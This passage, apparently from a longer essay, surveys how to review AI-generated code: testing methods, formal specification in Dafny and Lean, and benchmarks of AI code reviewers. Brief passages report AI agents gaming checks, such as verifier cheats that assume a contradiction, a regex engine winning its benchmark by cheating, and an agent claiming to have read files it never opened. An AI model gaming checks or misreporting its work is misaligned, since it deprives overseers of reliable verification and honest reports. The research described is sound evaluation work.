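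Reviewers can also concentrate on the code where a mistake would do the most harm. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on work with researchers at Lund University, argues that reading every line doesn't scale and that tools should show reviewers which parts of a change are risky. A person who can review only 800 lines a day, as in Depierre's arithmetic, could then review the 800 that matter most. The team developed the framework with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more, but did not test whether it helps anyone find faults. The approach also depends on knowing which code is risky. In the SQLite rewrite, the mistake that slowed lookups was a check for three column names, which few people would have marked as risky before timing a lookup.

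### Which practices have measured support?

Reading code to explain it is the best-supported practice covered here. The professionals who worked out what each part of a program did and compared the result with the specification found more faults than those who tested it. The method takes time, so it suits a short algorithm better than a large change.

Spadini and colleagues' experiment supports naming an unusual kind of fault for reviewers to look for. A short checklist of faults that the project's reviewers have missed would apply that finding, though its benefit is inferred from the effect of a single comment. Asking for simpler code also has indirect support, because reviewers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

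The evidence for smaller changes is less direct than their popularity suggests. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment with 28 participants on splitting a change into logical parts. It concludes that splitting supports reviewers, which is a weaker claim than that they find more faults. The limit of 400 lines an hour comes from observing reviews, and people may read faster for reasons that also make them miss more, such as lack of interest.

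A second reviewer will probably find something that the first missed, but the gain may be small for the cost. According to Basili and Selby, Myers calculated that three-person reviews were less cost-effective than testing. An AI's comments may not be a good substitute for the second person. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professionals reviewed programs with and without an automated review. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the automated reviews increased the number of minor issues people found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

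Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of the reviews in one study, the reviewer started with the file shown first. The order in which a tool shows files is easy to change, so putting the core algorithm at the top is a sensible way to get it read while the reviewer is fresh. However, that figure does not measure what reviewers find.

Other recommendations are still based on opinion. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person, but they tested neither. Stricter reviewers may reject acceptable changes, since METR's maintainers approved only 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. It also seems sensible for reviewers to list what they did not check, as Harvey did for the multiplication algorithm. A note such as "I read the search but not the code that sorts its input" helps the next reviewer know where to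 start.

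## How much of the review can stronger tests and formal proofs replace?

Reviewers find few further problems after about an hour of reading, and in that hour a computer can run millions of short tests. Programmers have four well-established ways to test at that scale. They can also write a formal proof, which covers every permitted input.

### Four stronger kinds of test

The simplest method is differential testing, which means comparing the program with a slow one that is obviously right. Three nested loops are a slow way to solve 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, but they are hard to get wrong. Suppose a faster version first puts all the numbers in a set, then checks for each pair x, y whether −x − y is in the set. On the list (1, −2, 5), it takes the pair 1 and −2, finds 1 in the set and reports success, although it has used the same 1 twice.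 The three loops correctly report that no triple adds up to zero. Running both programs on a few thousand short random lists would expose the fault within seconds, without anyone having to work out the expected answers.

Comparing an algorithm's output with a slow program's can't check large inputs, because the slow program would take too long, and it misses any assumption that both programs share. The slow program may also be wrong. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected supposedly correct solutions to about 32,500 contest problems, and for 6.6% of the problems, all of those solutions were faulty.

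Property-based testing needs no second program. The tester states something that must be true of every output, and a tool such as the Python library Hypothesis generates inputs and checks that it holds. For the merging function, one property is that shuffling the input must not change the output. The original version fails this check because it returns (1,2), (5,6) if the intervals arrive in that order but only (5,6) if they arrive in reverse, which points to the undocumented assumption that the input is sorted. Properties also suit problems with several right answers, where comparing outputs directly would flag correct programs as wrong. About a quarter of the problems in HardTestGen's collection needed a special check for reasons like this.

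The weak point is the code that generates the inputs. Like a handwritten test, it can make the same assumption as the function, for example by producing only bookings in chronological order.

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records crashes and hangs, so it needs no expected answers. It would soon try an empty list on the merging function and find the crash, but it would not report the lost booking, which is a wrong answer rather than a crash. Fuzzers also try inputs that the specification forbids. When He and colleagues used the fuzzer AFL++ to make tests for contest problems, so many of its inputs were invalid that only about 30% of the correct programs passed, compared with 87% on their own tests. The sample was small, at 53 programs. A crash on a forbidden input can still help a reviewer, because it may reveal a precondition that nobody wrote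 down.

Mutation testing checks the tests rather than the program. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the suite after each. If every test still passes, the suite can't detect that fault. The merging function's only test, which uses the intervals (1,3), (2,6) and (8,10), still passes if `<=` becomes `<`, because no two of its intervals share an endpoint. It also passes if `end` replaces `max(last_end, end)`, although the function then turns (1,6), (2,3) into (1,3). Surviving faults like these suggest tests to add, but some survivors are harmless, and others can't be caught by tests that check only the output. For example, replacing `append` with the copying `+` makes the function quadratic without changing any answer.

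| Method | Slow code | Missing case | Undocumented assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a slow program | No | Yes, if small inputs trigger it | Yes, unless both programs share it |
| Property-based testing | Only with large inputs and a time limit | Yes, if it breaks a stated property | Yes, if the generated inputs violate it |
| Fuzzing | Only if the program hangs | Only if it causes a crash or hang | Only if it causes a crash or hang |
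| Mutation testing | No | Indirectly, through gaps in the tests | Indirectly, through gaps in the tests |

### Tests written by models

Detecting slow code requires a separate test that runs a large worst-case input under a time limit. Models can write such tests, but they often use only small inputs.

Researchers have used models to extend test suites since at least 2023, when EvalPlus, the project behind *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave a model the reference solution and had it write the first inputs. Later generators tried to do without a reference solution, and their tests can miss inefficient programs, as one problem in HardTestGen shows. The task is to find the price of the most expensive meal at a cafeteria that sells up to 100,000 main dishes and up to 100,000 side dishes but doesn't offer certain pairs. A program that tries every pair gives the right answer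 but may need 10 billion steps. A rival generator, AceCoder, produced 16 usable tests for this problem, none with more than five main dishes or five side dishes. The slow program passed because it had to try at most 25 pairs in each test.

AceCoder had a model write each input together with its expected answer. He and colleagues think this led the model to write only examples small enough for it to answer reliably. Longer examples were also more likely to contain a wrong answer, and AceCoder discarded any test that a second model's solution failed. For problems without a known solution, He and colleagues have a model write a slow brute-force program, which computes the answers for ten small inputs. They then add one input of the maximum size with no expected answer, and a program passes that test if it finishes in time. On 165 problems, their method cut the share of wrong programs that passed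 from 32.5% to 17.7%.

A large input is not always enough to expose a slow program. In another problem, a row of up to 100,000 squares has various heights, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never steps up. A slow program starts a new walk from every square. If the heights are random, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program is fast even on the longest row. If the heights fall steadily, every walk continues to the end of the row, for a total of about 5 billion steps. HardTestGen found this input by asking a model to describe several naive programs and then write inputs that would make them fail.

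Tests like these matter more for generated code. Among the wrong programs written by the three models in the study, 30.0% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs written by people. But even with HardTestGen's tests, 44% of the smallest model's passing programs on the hardest problems were wrong. Better models write better tests, at least on a sample of problems from the contest site AtCoder. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced GPT-4o as the test writer, the share of passing programs that were correct rose from 84% to 93% at the hardest level.

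Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, tested LLMs on two skills, using 500 contest problems with 200 wrong human submissions for each. The first, fault coverage, is the share of wrong programs that a set of tests catches. With 20 tests per problem, the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached 95.7%, close to the 97.2% of two human experts, who attempted only 20 of the problems. The second, fault exposure, is harder because the model sees one wrong program and has a single input to make it fail. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8% of the time and the experts 93.3%. The benchmark, TestCase-Eval, was not designed to test for slow code, but some of the submissions had exceeded the time limit, and the models exposed only 16% to 28% of those.

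The 95.7% is inflated because many wrong submissions share the same few mistakes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built a benchmark without that repetition. For each problem, they made a table with a row for every wrong program and a column for every official test, and entered 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If two programs have the rows 001 and 010, a third with the row 011 adds nothing, since its row is the sum of the other two. They kept only programs whose rows could not be built from one another, and chose rows that overlapped as little as possible. This left 9,347 programs for 877 problems. The best combination of model and test-generation method, Claude Sonnet 4 with HardTestGen's method, caught 63% of them.

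The models often failed to produce inputs of the largest permitted size. Their code for generating huge graphs ran out of memory or time before it had produced a usable test. This failure probably matters more than the 63% suggests, because Luo and colleagues kept only programs that gave wrong answers and excluded those that were merely slow.

Neither benchmark seems to have results for models from late 2026. An agent that runs its own generator will detect the crash and can retry, so missing boundary tests should be less common now.

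### Specifying a sort

Before anyone can prove a program correct, somebody has to write down what it must do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a first attempt at specifying a sort might be:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, the Q of a Hoare triple. This one requires every item in the output `b` to be no larger than any later item. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

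Requiring `b` to be as long as `a` would not help much, since the program could return a list of zeros. Nor is it enough for both lists to contain the same values, because (1, 2) contains the same values as (2, 1, 1). The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, in which every value occurs exactly as often as before:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With both lines, every list of whole numbers has exactly one permitted output. The smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. A proof that a program meets this specification therefore covers the empty list, the one-item list, repeated values and every other edge case. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did a similar check on some of the hardest specifications in *AlgoVeri*, their benchmark of 77 classical algorithms. They removed one requirement at a time and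 showed that the remaining ones allowed unwanted behavior.

Neither line limits the running time. Merge sort satisfies them in O(n log n) steps and bubble sort in O(n²). A program that tries every rearrangement of the list until it finds one in order also satisfies them, and Dafny could verify it. Twenty different items have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, rearrangements, so at a billion a second this program could take 77 years.

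*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents can satisfy the specifications in VERINA and AlgoVeri with exponential-time programs, because neither benchmark limits running time. Slow programs are also often easier to prove correct, which favors them when a model's only goal is a verified program. For example, searching a sorted list from start to finish needs only a short induction, while binary search needs an invariant about the remaining range and a proof that every position stays within the list. On AlgoVeri, Dafny verified Gemini 3 Flash's programs for 56% of the tasks, but the score fell to 40% once a second model also checked that each program used the requested algorithm. Some of the rejected programs used a simplified version of that algorithm. Others contained cheats, such as telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which it can derive anything.

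A specification can include running time, as the Lean statement about integer multiplication does by specifying a type of machine and counting its steps. But this makes both the specification and the proof more work to write.

A precondition can also exclude the hard inputs without drawing attention to itself. Suppose the author of the sorting specification adds:

```dafny
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] != a[j]
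```

A precondition for a sorting program might permit only lists without repeated values. A program that puts the items in a set, which discards repeats, and returns them in order would then meet the whole specification, even though it turns (2, 1, 1) into (1, 2). Someone who sees only the word "verified" would not know that the program drops repeated values. If a precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it, and the verifier can accept any program.

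### How often models produce verified code

Proofs about programs used to take so much skilled labor that hardly anybody wrote them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked models to write a program and a proof for each specification that passed quality checks. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust code) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. The tasks differed between languages, so the three success rates are not directly comparable.

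AlgoVeri, published in February 2026, set harder tasks, the same ones in all three languages. In Lean, the best model produced a verified program for 26% of them. By November, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues had produced verified Lean programs for all 77 tasks (*Eureka*, 2026). Their system uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, and costs about 9 cents a task on average. It also proved 188 of the 189 programs supplied in VERINA correct, and showed that the remaining theorem is false as stated because it lacks a necessary precondition. To prevent cheating, a separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof contains no gaps or extra axioms.

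The perfect score on AlgoVeri does not show that the programs are fast, because Ganguly and colleagues counted a task as solved once the checker accepted the proof. In August, Li and colleagues also required a particular algorithm or running time, and the best score on the same 77 tasks was 48.1%, with Claude Opus 4.7. The two groups used different models, software and budgets, so someone would have to read Eureka's programs to find out how many are slow.

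Real software is also harder to verify than textbook algorithms. Li and colleagues made tasks from 108 open-source libraries. Each task requires several functions that work together. For instance, a program that stores a setting under a name must return that setting when somebody looks up the name. Their best system solved 22.2% of these tasks, which Eureka did not attempt.

### Faults in the specification

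CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks, seemed very difficult when it appeared in 2025 because the best systems completed only one task from start to finish. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave it to agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents reported errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. On tasks with sound specifications, the best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Another 13 tasks had English descriptions with a second reasonable reading, and the scoring method rejected specifications based on that reading.

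In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) apply mutation testing to specifications. They alter a verified program and use Dafny to check the altered version against the same specification. If Dafny accepts it, they use Hypothesis to search for an input on which the two programs give different answers. Any such input proves that the specification permits more than one answer, and they call such a specification weak.

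One of their examples is a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so Dafny also accepted a program that always returns 0. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462.

Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 specifications and found that 3,323 (85%) were weak. Not all of these are faulty, because sometimes several answers are acceptable. A program that sorts bookings by start time alone may put (1,3) before or after (1,2), and most users won't care. The specifications came from two benchmarks, not software in use, so the 85% can't be applied to careful industrial work. But people do overrate specifications. In the smaller benchmark, people had judged 218 specifications by hand. The researchers overturned 20 of those judgments,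 and in 19 of them a person had called a weak specification strong.

Well-known verified systems have had similar faults, and Silva and colleagues summarize several that earlier researchers found. The specification for IronFleet, a set of verified programs for keeping several computers in agreement, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. When researchers disabled the code that discards repeated requests, the program still passed verification. In a bank, that change could charge a customer twice for one payment. CompCert, a verified C compiler, used a model of the PowerPC processor that set no limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction, although a real instruction has a fixed number of bits for it. A later project, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass, in six verified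 Dafny systems.

The verified program may also differ from the one that people run. Dafny's `int`, like the integers in Bentley's proof of binary search, has no largest value, so a Dafny proof using `int` does not rule out an overflow in a Java copy of the program. A language model may change a program's meaning when translating it into a proof language, so *AutoSpec* (2026) converts Rust programs to Lean mechanically. A reviewer must trust the conversion tool but need not compare two versions of every program.

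### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Once a checker has accepted a proof, the reviewer no longer needs to ask whether the program handles a one-item list, always finishes its loop and stays within the list's bounds. These questions take up much of an ordinary review, and the proof settles them for every permitted input. The reviewer instead has to ask whether the specification permits the inputs users will send, whether it rules out useless programs, and whether its arithmetic matches the real machine's.

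A good first check of a specification is whether a trivial program would satisfy it, such as one that returns an empty list, returns 0 or returns its input unchanged. For the preconditions, the reviewer can check that each of the usual boundary inputs is either permitted or excluded for a good reason. A list with repeated values would expose the faulty sorting precondition.

Tests can also help check specifications. Li and colleagues ran the original libraries on test inputs and confirmed that the answers satisfied the specifications. They then altered the libraries' behavior, and the specifications rejected 98.6% of the alterations. Because this method treats the existing library as correct, a specification that passes may also require code to reproduce the library's bugs.

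Unless the specification limits running time, reviewers still need to check it by counting steps and timing the program as the input doubles, as described earlier. For a small script, writing a specification and a proof may take more effort than it is worth, and an hour spent comparing the script's output with that of a slow version could be enough. Proofs make the most sense for code that many people rely on and whose purpose can be stated in a few lines, such as a sort or a search.

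A proof also can't establish what the users want. A checker can confirm that the merging function joins (1,3) and (3,5), or that it keeps them apart, but somebody still has to decide which the specification should require.

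## How well do AI reviewers find these faults?

AI reviewers can read a code change in minutes. In 2026, the best ones found well over half of the known bugs in ordinary changes to open-source projects. It is much less clear how well they notice slow algorithms, because most studies left out slow code.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a single request to a language model. The model receives the changed lines with the pull request's title and description, and returns a list of comments, each with a file, a line, a problem and its severity. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models this way and also had them criticize and revise their first list. All four found more of the known faults after revising.

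A reviewing agent can also open other files, search the project and run code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Running code sometimes settled whether a fault was real. For example, Claude Opus 5 installed a project's build tools to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

A person then decides which comments are right, sometimes after a second model has removed the weakest ones. Agents can also rank their own comments. In the same study, 89% of the known bugs that agents found were in their first three comments, so a reader who stops there misses few of them.

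An agent's account of its own work also needs checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a review in which Claude Fable 5 reported reading all of the roughly 100 configuration files. It had never opened 22 of them, including the one with the only planted fault, a disabled fraud alarm.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right, and recall is the share of the faults that the reviewer finds. Suppose a change contains ten faults. One reviewer makes five comments, four of which identify different faults, so its precision is 4/5 = 80% and its recall is 4/10 = 40%. Another makes 20 comments and finds eight faults, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. The second reviewer finds twice as many faults, but somebody has to rule out 12 wrong comments instead of one. At five minutes each, that takes an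 hour, which is about as long as a person can review code effectively.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compares AI reviewers on 50 pull requests in which people had listed 136 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 172 comments, of which 56 matched a listed problem (33% precision, 41% recall). Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, was about as precise but found fewer of the listed problems, with 30 matches in 85 comments (35% precision, 22% recall).

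Precision is the harder of the two to measure because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real program. A correct comment about an unlisted fault counts as a mistake unless somebody checks it separately.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the faulty code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

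Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same kind of code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models. The contractors made fewer comments, and some did not know the libraries involved. The models also invented more bugs than people did. Because the code was short, the result is weak evidence about how well the models would review changes to a large project.

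### Benchmarks and field studies since then

Models often misjudged small programs in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025). Even with the problem description, GPT-4o was right about whether AI-written code was correct 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%.

Benchmarks from 2026 use real projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* collected 1,000 pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and Pereira and colleagues collected 174. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents 20 whole projects as they stood in January 2025. Maintainers fixed 2,457 bugs in these projects over the next 18 months, and *PROBE* counted how many of them the agents could find.

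| Study | Reviewer with the highest recall | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% in the first five comments | Not measured |
| Kumar and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 33.7% | 42% to 98% "useful", depending on the judge |
| Paina and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 6.7% |

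Much of the spread in recall comes from differences in the tasks and the models. In the study with Claude Opus 5, people had caught half of the bugs during review and missed the other half until after they accepted the change. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Pereira and colleagues used only bugs that people had missed in review. GPT-5 mini was tested in both studies and found about a third of the missed bugs in each, so the two benchmarks roughly agree and Claude Opus 5 is a much better reviewer. The models also improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of all the bugs, and five months later Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%.

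Recall fell by up to 25.5% on two very large private code bases at one company. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

The precision figures depend on which findings are counted as correct. Only 6.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. But when Paina and colleagues had a panel of other models try to reproduce a sample of the unmatched findings from nine models, the panel confirmed 84% as real bugs. A person who graded some of these findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases that both could decide. Most of the findings were therefore true, but they described bugs that maintainers had not fixed and may never fix.

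Ratings of usefulness vary even more. Pereira and colleagues had three models judge GPT-5 mini's comments, and the share rated useful ranged from 42% to 98% depending on the judge. A reviewer whose comments are rated useful can still miss most faults. On average, the judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known faults.

AI reviewers do better with a small, well-chosen piece of code. When Paina and colleagues asked agents to audit an entire project in one session, the agents found fewer than 1% of the bugs. Dividing the files among many sessions raised that share roughly tenfold. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), all eight models got worse at reviewing pull requests as they received more of the surrounding code. That benchmark scores a model against comments people made, so it may penalize correct comments about problems those people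 didn't mention.

Security flaws seem to be relatively easy for current models to find. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that conversations between people about human-written code led to related changes more often than those involving an AI agent. The agents' comments may have been worse, or developers may simply have ignored them more readily. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many issues that the reviewers had not, and about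 40% of those were meaningful.

### Slow code, missing cases and hidden assumptions

These benchmarks contain almost no slow algorithms. When filtering, Pereira and colleagues treated performance improvements as something a review could not have prevented, and only two of the 174 faults in their tests concern performance. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also excluded performance work from its set of bugs found after merging.

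Kumar and colleagues included 16 performance samples, such as code that queries a database once per row. Four of their five models found none of these faults, and the fifth found 4.5%. This is weak evidence because the models were mostly small, and the paper also reports that combining two models' findings lowered recall, which is impossible if it measured individual and combined recall the same way. Still, the paper plausibly attributes the missed faults to the fact that the changed lines rarely show how much data the code will process.

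Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs by type. Unhandled boundary values, such as an empty list or a zero, made up 13.9% of the agents' findings and 9.1% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that omitted a whole kind of supported input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. An agent may therefore be good at noticing that a date parser crashes on empty text, but less likely to notice that the parser lacks a format its users need. Needlessly slow code was rare in both groups, at 0.4% of the findings and 0.8% of the fixes. These percentages are shares of each group's total, so they do not measure recall for any type.

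No benchmark here counts undocumented assumptions separately, but the failures in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* suggest that these assumptions are hard for AI reviewers to find. The odds that an agent found a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other code, project knowledge or a test run. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so when they missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it.

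In some cases the AI reviewers relied on the author's explanation of the code. One change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, contained a wrong condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and every model approved the change. A reviewer who works backwards from the line, as described earlier, does not rely on such statements.

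### Can a model recognize a poor choice of algorithm?

In *Flagging poor algorithm choice* (Shape of Code, 2026), the software researcher Derek Jones argues that once models have made ordinary coding mistakes rare, the next use for them will be flagging poorly chosen algorithms. He asks how well they do this in scientific software, where the choice can greatly affect speed and accuracy, but does not measure it. He reports only a small informal check, in which ChatGPT did well at identifying a formula from the numerical constants in the code, searching the web every time.

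Jones also explains that the task is difficult because the right choice depends on the expected input size, which can grow as more people use the program. A model that sees only the code lacks this information. A proper test would need a large collection of good and bad choices, and Jones knows of none. Until there is one, it makes sense to tell an AI reviewer the expected input size and ask for the worst-case resource use at that size.

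Luu, whose AI-built regex engine had won its benchmark by cheating, has tried using models to assess other people's claims about speed. *The benchmarkpocalypse* reports that the models' assessments correlated with Luu's own but were "often quite wrong". This is one engineer's experience, without figures, but it is a reason to time a program even after a model has rated it as fast.

### Does a model repeat its own mistakes?

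A common worry is that a model cannot see its own errors because it will reason the same way twice. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this with 116 contest problems. One model wrote a program, and then the same model or another one read it and returned a final version without running anything. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

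| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs, so the worry about models reviewing their own code is too strong as usually stated. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of the same 33. Each model repaired three of Claude Opus 4.7's ten failed programs. They differed more in how often they broke working code, since GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude Opus 4.7's working programs and Claude Opus 4.7 broke three of its own. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it had written the code. Letting the better model write the program would also have been cheaper, because Claude Opus 4.7 alone did about as well as the pair at half the cost.

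An AI reviewer that only comments cannot break a working program by itself, but somebody still has to check each comment before changing the code.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and technical writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two reviews by that same model, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer and not from using two different models. The records of the same-model reviews lack the model's raw output, and Song excluded one run because its origin was doubtful.

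Starting a new conversation made no significant difference in Song's experiment. But Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote more revealing tests when they started afresh, so it is still an easy precaution.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* compared several ways to get a second opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found about 57% of the bugs in its first five comments. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 61%, and combining reviews from three different models raised it to 60%, but both cost more than three times as much. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list raised it to 63% at no extra cost.

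Different models also tend to miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same projects. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but only a 5% chance of finding one that they had all missed. Adding a second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than adding a different kind of check, such as having a person use the program or running a test that times it.

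### What a person adds

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* estimates that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of its bugs, but no one worked with the agent to produce that figure. People had caught half of the bugs during the original reviews, and the agent found 64.2% of the rest:

50% + 0.642 × 50% = 82.1%.

The sum is right only if people who have read an AI's comments still catch everything they would have caught without them. The experiment with 29 professionals described earlier is a reason to doubt this, because the automated reviews redirected their attention without helping them find more of the serious problems. Models have improved since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an agent as good as Claude Opus 5.

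McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they mainly improved precision.

Besides deleting wrong comments, an expert can recognize a fix for a problem the program does not have, as Vendetect's author did with Claude's fix, and a maintainer can judge which of an agent's many real findings are worth fixing. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, people were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents did relatively better on severe bugs. The roles can even be reversed for a result like the new multiplication algorithm, where Harvey relied on Claude to explain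 an argument that he could not follow alone.

If AI comments redirect attention, an expert may do better to read the core of the algorithm before opening them. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two tools, one that presented an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Most preferred having the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how much was at stake. The study did not compare how many faults they found.
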